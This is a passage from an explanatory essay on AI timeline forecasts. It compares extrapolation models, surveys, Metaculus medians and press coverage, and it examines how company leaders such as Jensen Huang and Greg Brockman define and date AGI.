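| Required horizon | Wait with steady doubling | Wait with faster and faster doubling |
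|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 38 months | 25 months |
| 3 years | 44 months | 27 months |
| 125 years | 65 months | 33 months |

If the doubling time is constant, the choice between a requirement of 1 year and one of 125 years changes the forecast date a great deal, but if doublings keep getting faster, every requirement falls within 40 months. The effect of a milestone's wording therefore depends on the shape of the trend, which is disputed. In December 2025, Kokotajlo reported that switching his version of the model to a steady exponential delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034. With a doubling time of about four months, the steady exponential gave 2030.

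### Speed-ups instead of time horizons

In August, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that perhaps no finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and added two other ways of estimating when the milestone will be reached. Of the two, it prefers extrapolating coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the project assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

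Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the automated coder. The wait is then

5 · log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] ≈ 21 months

which gives May 2028. The full model has a median uplift of 32 at that milestone, and using this figure adds only three and a half months. The exact requirement matters less here than it did with horizons, where the authors' guesses ranged from 1 year to 125.

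The present level no longer cancels out, however, because Kokotajlo has to estimate it separately. An April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff gave an average uplift of 4, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, and starting from 1.2 would lengthen the wait to 33 months. METR thinks its figures are too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part, and the project thinks the Anthropic staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

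An uplift in coding is also a different milestone from an uplift in research. METR (2026) converts one into the other with a standard economic formula (Cobb-Douglas). If researchers spend a share β of their time on coding, and AI multiplies the code they produce by *M* without helping with anything else, their research output is multiplied by

U = M^β

Researchers who spend half their time on coding become about 2.8 times as productive when they produce eight times as much code. To make them ten times as productive, AI would have to multiply their code output by a hundred. If code output follows Kokotajlo's trend, the milestone "AI makes our researchers ten times as productive" comes about 17 months after "AI makes our coding ten times as productive".

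The other new method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which the authors assume is currently growing five to seven times a year. At sixfold growth, revenue doubles in 4.6 months, so doubling the revenue they require for an automated coder moves the forecast date 4.6 months later. Several readers distrusted this method most. One argued that adoption and financing terms can keep revenue rising while capability doesn't improve. Another pointed out that competition could hold revenue down even as capability rises.

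### From a fifth of tasks to all of them

Other models define milestones by the share of tasks AI can do. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, from 2023, splits AI research and development into many tasks and estimates how much more effective compute AI needs to do all of them than to do 20%. If AI needs *G* times as much, and effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, it reaches the second threshold log *G* / log *g* years after the first. If *G* is 10,000, for example, this takes four years at tenfold growth and two years at hundredfold growth. Faster growth shortens the wait for the first threshold in the same proportion, so the model supports converting dates by a fixed ratio between the waits more than by a fixed number of years. The ratio is only approximate, because AI in the model also speeds up research as it takes over more tasks.

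With Davidson's own inputs, the model put artificial general intelligence in 2040. The AI Futures Project reports that computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and that updated inputs move the date for the same milestone about a decade earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a related model from Epoch AI, gives 2034 with its median inputs.

Thomas Kwa offers a simpler conversion in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). His model has eight inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. The automated share *f* of AI research follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as effective compute *E* grows:

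f = 1 / [1 + (E₅₀/E)^v]

Here *E₅₀* is the effective compute at which AI does half the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly progress turns into automation. People do only the tasks that remain, so their work goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. The next table uses *v* = 1/3, which is within Kwa's range, and holds growth constant at his starting rates of 2.6 times a year for computing power and 5 times a year for algorithms, which multiply to 13 times a year.

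| Share automated | Speed-up of human work | Effective compute compared with the 50% level | Years after 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 10 times | 729 | 2.6 |
| 99% | 100 times | About 970,000 | 5.4 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | About 1 billion | 8.1 |
| 100% | No limit | No finite amount | Never |

Going from 90% to 99% takes about as long as going from 50% to 90%. Respondents to the 2018 survey instead expected 90% to 99% to take 25 years and 50% to 90% to take 15. Their forecasts covered all paid work, not only AI research, and they may have thought the last tasks would be unusually hard or that progress would slow.

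The last row reflects Kwa's deliberate choice of cautious assumptions, under which AI never automates everything. In the AI Futures Model, the corresponding curve for coding approaches 105%, so it crosses 100% on a definite date. Kwa calls the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary. The model's developers set the ceiling above 100% because they find it unrealistic that humans would always remain better at some important coding tasks. The choice of ceiling can determine whether a milestone defined by "all" tasks, unlike one defined by 99%, is ever reached.

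A similar problem affects the uplift method. On Kwa's formula, a twentyfold speed-up means AI does 95% of the work. If people are essential for the other 5%, a company that fired them would produce nothing, so AI could reach the required uplift and still not be an automated coder. A reader of the August update made nearly this objection, arguing that forecasters need evidence of AI working without human coders. A reply in the AI Futures Project discussion was that AI is taking over coding gradually, so uplift shows how close AI is to doing all of it. That is plausible for most of the transition, but it assumes the last few tasks resemble the earlier ones.

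### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report, known as "biological anchors", estimates the computation needed to train transformative AI by comparison with the human brain, and dates its arrival to when a developer could afford that much computation. The model can convert a person's opinions on hardware prices, spending and algorithms into a date for transformative AI, even if that person has never given one.

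The organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament tried this. They asked participants about some of the model's inputs and kept Cotra's own estimates of the computation required. Hadshar gives the results for superforecasters:

| | Superforecasters' inputs | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation affordable by 2030 | About 3% | About 8% |
| By 2050 | About 20% | About 46% |
| By 2100 | About 61% | About 78% |
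| Median date | About 2080 | 2040 |

Cotra's percentages come from 2020, when her median was 2050. She revised it to 2040 in 2022. The superforecasters' inputs produce a date 30 years from her original median, compared with 40 years from the revised one.

With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave about a 35% chance by 2070, but their direct forecast for transformative AI by that year was 3.75%. Part of the difference comes from the definitions, since the model estimates when the training computation becomes affordable, while the direct question was about actual growth in world output. The rest may come from Cotra's estimate of the computation required, which the superforecasters never endorsed. Hadshar warns against treating the model's result as their view.

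Cotra expected the probability that the required computation is affordable to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the near term, because data, testing or regulation could delay the technology. She expected it to understate the chance by the 2070s, since somebody would probably have found another way to build the technology by then.

### Errors that every date shares

An error in a model's scale affects every date that the modeler reads from it, whereas a survey respondent can misjudge one milestone and still be right about others. The AI Futures Project's revisions show how large such errors can be. Its April 2025 model put the "superhuman coder", a more demanding version of the automated coder, in January 2027 with median inputs, and its December 2025 model put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those five years to a smaller boost from AI that partly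 automates research. The older model left out diminishing returns to software research and contained a bug that exaggerated the boost. Slower growth in computing power and staff, the computing power needed for experiments, and revised estimates of other inputs each added about a year.

Kwa mainly criticizes the input that decides whether doublings speed up. He says changing it alone can move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, and he doubts that anyone can estimate it well, because time horizon is too poorly defined. No change of requirement discussed above moves a date nearly as far. His own model doesn't use time horizons, and it still predicts that AI will do more than 99% of AI research in 2032. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. But he spent only about 15 hours on his model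 and took many inputs from other models and from asking around. He also thinks it probably can't be tested against data from before 2026, because AI had automated so little research by then.

METR said in May 2026 that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so nobody can yet check the trend past that limit. A one-year requirement, about 2,000 working hours, is seven doublings past it, and a 125-year requirement is 14 doublings past it.

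The three methods in the August update gave similar dates for the automated coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same three people chose the inputs for every method. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, except Lifland, who had seen the simple uplift model's output before he set his uplift inputs. They also acknowledge they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

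Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test the assumptions of such models and compare their predictions with events. The AI Futures Project does some of this itself by grading the scenario *AI 2027*, in which coding is fully automated in early 2027. The project estimates that events since April 2025 have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, depending on which measures are included. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, which Kokotajlo also considers, it would arrive in early 2028.

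## How published median dates get compared and misreported

By November 2026, a reader looking up when AI would reach human level could find median dates from September 2027 to 2098. The table below lists ten, from surveys, a forecasting platform and modelers.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers when AGI would arrive, meaning a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Adding these shares puts the middle respondent near the start of the three-to-five-year band.

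| Date | Milestone | Feasibility or deployment | Statistic and condition | Who was asked | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | One system meets Metaculus's four weak criteria | Feasibility | Median, weighted toward recent forecasts | About 1,800 Metaculus users | October 2026 |
| November 2028 | AI can automate 95% of US remote jobs (TED-AI) | Feasibility | Median, if nobody deliberately slows progress | Kokotajlo | August 2026 |
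| 2029 or 2030 | AGI as Cybernews defines it | Feasibility | Middle answer among time bands | 103 researchers | October 2026 |
| 2030 | AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | Feasibility | Median | Forecasting Research Institute experts | April–May 2026 |
| November 2030 | One system meets Metaculus's four strong criteria | Feasibility | Median, weighted toward recent forecasts | About 1,900 Metaculus users | October 2026 |
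| 2032 | AI does more than 99% of AI research | Feasibility | Output of a model | Thomas Kwa of METR | 2026 |
| 2042 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers (HLMI) | Feasibility | Pooled 50% date; earlier rounds assumed undisrupted science | AI Impacts survey respondents | December 2024 |
| 2047 | Most of the institute's panelists agree that AGI exists | A product on sale, then a verdict | Median year, if this happens before 2100 | Superforecasters | April–May 2026 |
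| 2050 | The same | The same | The same | Experts | April–May 2026 |
| 2098 | Machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply (FAOL) | Feasibility | Pooled 50% date | AI Impacts survey respondents | December 2024 |

None of these dates is for AI in wide use, though individual forecasters sometimes estimate that too. In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives an even chance that AI will be intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He then gives even odds that AI will be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after that point. A headline writer could take a date for "AGI" from the first forecast or a much later one for "AI takes over office work" from the second.

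### What separates two of the dates

The survey's date for every task (2042) is about 11 years later than Metaculus's date for the strong question (November 2030). The two forecasts use different definitions and formats, and different people made them at different times.

The effect of time is the easiest to estimate, because Metaculus updates its forecast continuously. Around the start of 2025, just after researchers answered the survey, the strong question's date was mid-2031. Comparing forecasts from the same winter would narrow the gap by only about seven months.

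Question format probably matters more. The AI Impacts survey has traditionally asked half its respondents for years and half for probabilities, while Metaculus users spread their probability over a range of dates, which is closer to giving years. In 2023, respondents who gave years had a median forecast of 17 years until AI could do every task, compared with 24 years in the combined forecast. If the same ratio held in 2024, the median from respondents who gave years would have been about 2037. On this rough estimate, format accounts for about five years of the gap.

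That leaves a gap of five or six years to be explained by differences in the definitions and the forecasters, and the two groups had no common question that would separate these effects. Doing every task is harder in most respects than passing four tests, so the definitions should make the survey's date later. But the forecasters were also recruited differently. Metaculus users choose the site and the question, whereas the survey team wrote to 19,874 addresses and analyzed answers from 1,580 people. According to Portfolio, the team thinks its sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues the team used to find participants.

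Other pairs of rows come closer to isolating one factor. The panel's experts and superforecasters answered the same question in the same weeks, and their dates are three years apart. The two groups in the AI Impacts survey were drawn from the same population and surveyed in the same month, but one was asked about tasks and the other about occupations, and their dates are 56 years apart.

### How summaries change the milestone

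Sarma and colleagues' report for RAND misstates both definitions in the AI Impacts survey's best-known comparison, between HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL). Its summary says that FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", but AI Impacts defines FAOL by whether machines "could be built" to do the work. The report later gives the survey's definition of HLMI as machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Elsewhere, it credits that definition to an earlier survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), whose median respondent put an even chance of HLMI at around 2040 to 2050. The AI Impacts question on HLMI was about every task, as the RAND summary correctly says.

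Both survey questions were about feasibility, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap between the forecast dates. Together, the two changes make the gap look natural, because one would expect a long wait between machines that match typical workers in most professions and an economy that has automated all of them.

The mistake could affect policy. Sarma and colleagues suggest that labor and education policy can follow observed economic effects, which leave more time to respond than new capabilities do. A reader who mistook the gap between 2047 and 2116 for an adoption delay might think governments will have two generations to adjust after machines can do everything. The survey does not support that conclusion, because neither date is about adoption.

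The RAND researchers disclose that language models wrote most of their report's prose, and they list conflating distinct concepts among the errors they had to correct in drafts. It is unclear whether a model or a person introduced these two errors.

Press accounts of the survey tend to lead with the HLMI date. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* has it in the headline and describes the survey as released "this month". A journal had just published the paper, in October 2025, but respondents had answered the survey two years earlier. By that October, the survey team had already collected another round of answers, which put the date at 2042. It did not publish them until September 2026, more than 18 months after collecting them.

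Campanella (2024), in a commentary for Project Syndicate, writes that nearly 3,000 experts gave a 50% chance by 2047 of an AGI that beats humans at "any cognitive task". The survey asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, rather than about AGI or cognitive tasks alone. Machines that can do every task can do every cognitive task, so the respondents' median for Campanella's milestone should be 2047 or earlier. Campanella also overstates the number of experts, since only 1,714 of the 2,778 participants contributed to the HLMI date.

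An article that reports both dates can still misexplain the gap between them. Vive USA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?* leads with 2047 but also gives 2116, and correctly describes the later date as one for technical possibility. It then says the difference matters because machines able to outdo people at any task would not necessarily eliminate all jobs at once, which confuses technical possibility with adoption, as the RAND report does.

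Specialists tend to drop the second date too, as Adamczewski found in papers that cite the survey. AI Impacts itself wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the expected time to "human-level performance" had fallen by one to five decades in the 2023 results. This range combines a drop of 13 years for HLMI with a drop of 48 years for FAOL, as if both were uncertain estimates of a single change.

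Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* merges milestones more openly. It introduces "superintelligence or AGI" as one future system that could outperform humans at everything. It then sets several executives' predictions, for different milestones and years, against the rapid-progress scenario for 2030 from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, and reports that experts gave the executives' timeline a 23% chance. (The 23% was a forecast of how panelists would vote, as the institute's corrected wording now says.)

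The rapid scenario includes cures for cancer and novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and many definitions of AGI require neither. So even if the scenario did have a 23% chance, that would not be the chance of AGI by 2030. An expert who agreed with Bouchard that even the slow scenario comes close to AGI could reject the rapid one and still expect AGI by 2030. Gizmodo's headline may be right that the average expert expects slower progress than the executives do, but the 23% figure doesn't measure how much slower.

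### The reporting of the *AI 2027* revisions

In January 2026, the AI Futures Project published a correction to several newspapers' coverage of its new model. It said that some articles implied the authors had been confident of a date in 2027, and that others compared unlike statistics or attributed one author's results to another.

The old figure in these stories, 2027, was the year the authors had considered most likely. The new figure was often the model's output with every input set to its median, which can differ considerably from the median of many simulations. The project's website also showed results based on Lifland's inputs by default, and several newspapers attributed those results to Kokotajlo. TechCentral.ie makes a similar comparison, reporting that Kokotajlo and his colleagues now expect autonomous coding in the early 2030s "rather than in 2027".

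The project's own record allows a fairer comparison. It treats a bare year as the middle of that year.

| Forecast | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous coding, as reported | 2027 | Early 2030s | At least three years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About two and a half years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About three and a half years |

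Kokotajlo's most likely year seems to have moved even less. Ord's 2026 essay shows a curve from Kokotajlo that peaks in 2028, one year after the old peak.

The coverage also mixed up milestones, which the correction doesn't discuss. The 2027 coding date was for the superhuman coder, but the new model forecasts the automated coder, which one AI Futures Project author calls a somewhat weaker milestone. A weaker milestone should be reached earlier, so comparing the two dates understates how far the forecast for either milestone moved.

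The Independent reported that automated coding and superintelligence would take longer than the group had predicted. It explained the revision by quoting a post by Kokotajlo that said "around 2030". According to the project's record, he wrote the post in November 2025, before the new model came out, and the date was for AGI. The Irish Examiner's headline, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, strays further from the forecast. The article's opening sentence says Kokotajlo expects autonomous coding to take longer, but the headline presents this as a delay in human extinction.

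The authors accept some of the blame because they had not prominently displayed their old medians or their new most likely year. They have since made Kokotajlo's inputs the website's default. They also wrote to each publication's contact address, and one publication replied, denying that its article contained any error.

### Disagreement under one definition

Better labels would remove many false contrasts, but forecasters would still disagree. In November 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, each gave a median date for when it would be possible to automate 99% of the jobs that were fully remote at the time. Kokotajlo's median was 2027, and the three medians spanned decades.

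All three also appear in FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), which charts individual forecasters' medians from about 2023 to April 2026. The chart uses a somewhat different milestone, the full automation of most cognitive labor, so changes in their medians since the 2023 discussion may partly reflect the new wording.

Kokotajlo and Lifland offer a longer comparison. They have worked together on *AI 2027* and the AI Futures Model, and the AI Futures Project has reconstructed their past medians for AGI:

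| | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 21 years |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | 11 years |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 3 years |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | About 4 years |

The earlier rows are less reliable because neither forecaster used today's definition throughout. By 2025 they were forecasting the same milestone with the same model, but they still differed by three or four years. New evidence about AI explains only part of their convergence. Lifland partly attributes his mid-2024 move from 2038 to 2035 to spending time around people with earlier dates.

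A larger sample shows the same kind of disagreement. Sarma and colleagues say that substantial differences remain even when definitions and information are held constant. They cite a Forecasting Research Institute question that asked its experts for the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less. People have less room to define this milestone differently than they do with "AGI", so most of the disagreement must be about what AI will be able to do.

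Two forecasts can show a real disagreement even when their definitions differ. If one person gives a later date for an easier milestone than another gives for a harder one, the definitions can't be the reason. Alexander's median in his Astral Codex Ten post is 2034 for AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was November 2028. His milestone is harder, yet his date is more than five years earlier. The difference in when they made their forecasts can't explain the gap either, because none of Kokotajlo's recorded AGI medians since 2021 is later than December 2030. If the two men adopted the same definition, the gap would probably grow.

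### Whether all forecasts are getting earlier

Many summaries say that AGI timelines are shrinking. *AGI/Singularity*, a market-research page by Dilmegani that claims to analyze 10,000 predictions, says timelines shortened after ChatGPT's release. It defines AGI as AI that matches human abilities across all tasks, but describes its AGI timeline as showing the expected year of "the singularity". A collection like this can't establish a trend, because adding new forecasters or easier milestones would change its dates even if nobody had changed their mind.

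Comparing each series only with its own past avoids that problem. The table gives selected readings and the date of each.

| Series | Forecast dates, in order | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, every task | 2061 (2016), 2060 (2022), 2047 (2023), 2042 (2024) | Earlier each time |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | 2136 (2016), 2164 (2022), 2116 (2023), 2098 (2024) | Later, then earlier |
| Metaculus, weak question | 2028 (2022), January 2026 (2023), August 2028 (July 2026), September 2027 (October 2026) | Earlier, later, earlier |
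| Metaculus, strong question | 2040 (2022), mid-2031 (turn of 2024 to 2025), June 2033 (October 2025), November 2030 (October 2026) | Earlier, later, earlier |
| Kokotajlo, AGI | 2050 (early 2020), 2027 (end of 2022), December 2030 (January 2026), November 2028 (August 2026) | Earlier, later, earlier |
| Lifland, AGI | 2060 (2021), 2031 (April 2025), January 2035 (January 2026), about mid-2033 (April 2026) | Earlier, later, earlier |

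All six series now give an earlier date than they did at their first reading, but only the series for every task moved earlier each time. For the weak question, four years of news about AI moved the date by at most a year. The starting point also matters, because Kokotajlo's date has moved later since the end of 2022.

The forecasts from the individual forecasters and Metaculus all moved to later dates during 2025. Wiblin (2026), in a podcast recorded that January, says that early dates became popular in the AI world after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, but that in the second half of 2025 forecasts moved to even later dates than before those models. The AI Impacts survey does not capture this swing because its latest answers come from December 2024.

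Comparing only the first and last dates can hide reversals in between. As evidence that forecasts have moved earlier, Sarma and colleagues say that Metaculus's median date for AGI went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. But from around the start of 2025 to October 2025, the median moved about two years later.

They also argue that agreement between independent methods strengthens the signal. But forecasters follow the same news and one another, so their forecasts are less independent than this suggests. Lifland's 2024 revision is a small example.

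Reporting forecasts as years remaining makes a shift toward earlier dates look larger, because the years remaining also shrink as time passes. Portfolio writes that the forecast horizon for HLMI shrank from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024. Eight years of that 27-year reduction are the time that passed between the two forecasts. Researchers moved the date itself by 19 years, from 2061 to 2042.

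The Forecasting Research Institute can track how the same panelists' forecasts change, though not yet for the AGI date, which it appears to have asked about only once. It has repeated a question about AI's impact by 2040, using a ten-level scale on which level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The institute reports that 264 experts and superforecasters answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026. The experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Across participants who answered twice, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

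## What company leaders mean when they give a date for AGI

Company leaders mostly give dates for AGI in interviews, press briefings and social media posts, whereas survey respondents and Metaculus users answer a written question. The interviewer may supply the definition of AGI, or there may be none. Leaders often don't say whether their date is a best guess, the earliest year they think possible or a goal for the company. According to 80,000 Hours, the leaders of AI companies were saying at the start of 2025 that AGI was two to five years away, without clearly defining it.

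### Jensen Huang's definitions

In March 2024, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was asked at Stanford how long AGI would take. He said it depended on the definition, according to *Nvidia CEO says AI could pass human tests in five years* (Nellis, 2024). If AGI meant passing human tests, Huang said, "I'm guessing in five years time, we'll do well on every single one." Five years from the talk would be about March 2029. By other definitions, AGI might be much further away, because scientists still disagree about how human minds work. SIEPR, the Stanford institute that hosted the talk, quotes him as saying that "you need to know what the definition of success is."

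Nellis opens his report by saying that AGI could arrive "in as little as five years". Huang had offered five years as a guess, but the paraphrase makes it sound like the earliest possible date. These two kinds of date can be far apart. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the pooled date for a 10% chance that machines could do every task was 20 years earlier than the date for a 50% chance.

Two years later, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Huang whether AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion within five to 20 years. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, according to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* He added that Fridman hadn't required the company to stay that valuable. Later in the conversation, he said there was zero chance that 100,000 AI agents could build Nvidia, which was then worth more than $4 trillion.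 His answer depended on how big the company had to be and how long it had to last.

Passing every human test and building a billion-dollar company are different milestones, and an AI could reach either without the other. It might produce one hugely popular app while failing many professional exams, or pass every exam and be hopeless at business. Building such a company would therefore not mean that Huang's 2029 milestone, passing every test, had arrived three years early.

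As the story spread, some reports also attributed Fridman's definition to Huang. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, writes that Huang defined AGI himself, and R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* calls the definition his "working definition".

On 26 August 2026, Huang told investors that "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI", and called such milestones "kind of senseless", according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Earnings*. "Many tasks" is a far lower standard than the 90%, 99% or 100% of tasks that surveys ask about. Eleven days later he announced that "AGI has arrived", crediting GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) notes that he gave no definition. His statements in March and August had already placed AGI's arrival before Astra's release, so in September he either had a stricter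 standard in mind or was using the word loosely to congratulate a customer.

### OpenAI's several definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous AI that does most economically valuable work better than people do. The company has also used a financial definition. Kahn recounts that Microsoft's 2019 investment gave it commercial rights to OpenAI's models up to, but not including, AGI. According to a 2024 report in The Information, the companies' 2023 contract defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. In March 2026, Kahn described OpenAI as nowhere near that mark, since its revenue was reportedly $13 billion in 2025 and it didn't expect to break even until 2030. AGI looked years away by that definition, though people could dispute whether a technology was capable of generating such profits before it had done so.

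Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". This claim is about method and gives no date, and "traditionally understood" doesn't specify a definition. At about the same time, he told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term". Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that he called it "a very poorly defined term" days before Astra's release.

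Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has been more willing to use the term AGI. Soon after Huang's interview with Fridman, R&D World quoted Brockman as saying he was "70 to 80% there" and that AGI would come "within the next couple years". He expected it to be "jagged", meaning much better at some things than others, but able to do almost any intellectual task that a person does on a computer. This loose definition covers only computer work, and "almost any" implies a high threshold without specifying it. The percentage is harder to use. If it means the share of tasks AI can already do, the rest may take longer than the first 70%, as respondents to the 2018 survey expected for paid work in general.

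At Astra's launch, Brockman moved the date for AGI to the present. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him as saying that people looking back in a couple of years would place the creation of AGI at "about this time, and I think it might be about this model". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the briefing. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

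Astra may fall short of the description he gave earlier in the year. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* lists its scores as 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on automating workflows with several steps. These tests may be harder than ordinary computer work, but the scores don't clearly show that Astra can do almost all such work.

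### The goal of an automated AI researcher

OpenAI has also set itself the goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company may set an ambitious date to help concentrate people and money, even if it will probably miss that date, so a goal doesn't have to be a median forecast. The milestone is narrower than most definitions of AGI, since an automated AI researcher wouldn't need to practise law or manage a shop.

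Whether AGI or an automated AI researcher comes first depends on the definition of AGI. If AGI has to do every intellectual job, it can't arrive before AI can do an AI researcher's job. If it only has to outperform humans at *most* valuable work, AI research could be among the exceptions, and AGI could come first. Sarma and colleagues also list a definition that equates AGI with automating AI research. Under that definition, OpenAI's March 2028 target is a target for AGI.

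Brockman evidently uses a lower standard. He suggested that AGI had arrived in September 2026, 18 months before the date by which his company hopes to automate AI research. The two statements are consistent only if his definition of AGI doesn't require the ability to do an AI researcher's whole job.

### Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

OpenAI didn't make Brockman's claim in its launch materials. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that the company's official account listed test results and left out the word AGI. It also says Brockman used the charter's definition, but it gives that definition as "systems generally smarter than humans", which is a different standard. A system could be generally smarter than humans and still be unable to do much of their work, for example because it can't perform physical tasks.

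The most prominent of those results came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments in which a player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores, which differ because of the software connecting the model to the games. With the standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves, Astra scored 62.7%. With software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9% and needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels.

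ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It expects a future AGI to solve ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software, so it treats this as a necessary condition, and Astra has not done so. Success would not be sufficient either, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize therefore writes that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

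Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, agreed on launch day. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the result impressive but no proof of AGI "despite the name of the task". He preferred to test Astra on ten tasks from his late-2024 bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. Replying to Huang three days later, he estimated that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

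Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. The consultancy notes that he helped develop another definition, AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and argues that several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence. Some of the tasks are indeed harder than that definition requires. According to Roytburg, one is writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, which very few well-educated adults could do. But Marcus chose the tasks almost two years before Astra, so he did not make his standard harder in response to it.

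Marcus also argues, with Quattrociocchi and Capraro in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that later definitions based on benchmarks or economic work weakened the idea as commercial incentives grew. But Kahn traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, whose definition already included usefulness in nearly any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Practical work was therefore part of the idea more than a decade before DeepMind or OpenAI existed.

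The table shows where each definition puts the arrival of AGI.

| AGI means AI that | Source of the definition | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Could build a company worth $1 billion, even briefly | Fridman's question to Huang | By March 2026, in Huang's view |
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's charter | Disputed, and no test covers most work |
| Could generate $100 billion in profits | OpenAI's reported 2023 contract with Microsoft | Still in the future as of March 2026, in Kahn's view |
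| Can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human | ARC Prize | Not shown by Astra's results |
| Matches a well-educated adult's range and proficiency | A team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety | In the future, according to the economist Basil Halperin |
| Does all ten tasks in the 2024 bet | Marcus and Brundage | In the future, according to Marcus |

Halperin told Roytburg that by the well-educated-adult standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He gave the example of GPT-5.6, which moved his playlists to another music service but needed three hours of supervision. Because GPT-5.6 is an earlier model, this is weak evidence about Astra.

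### Interests and inside knowledge

Huang had business reasons to praise Astra. OpenAI trained it on Nvidia chips, and he promised in his post that 400,000 more would come online next. The Next Web reports that Nvidia also invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026. Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data center in Texas, who had called the data center's home town the "birthplace of AGI". On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had at least as much inside knowledge of Astra as Huang, published an essay in which he called for extreme caution and predicted voluntary slowdowns.

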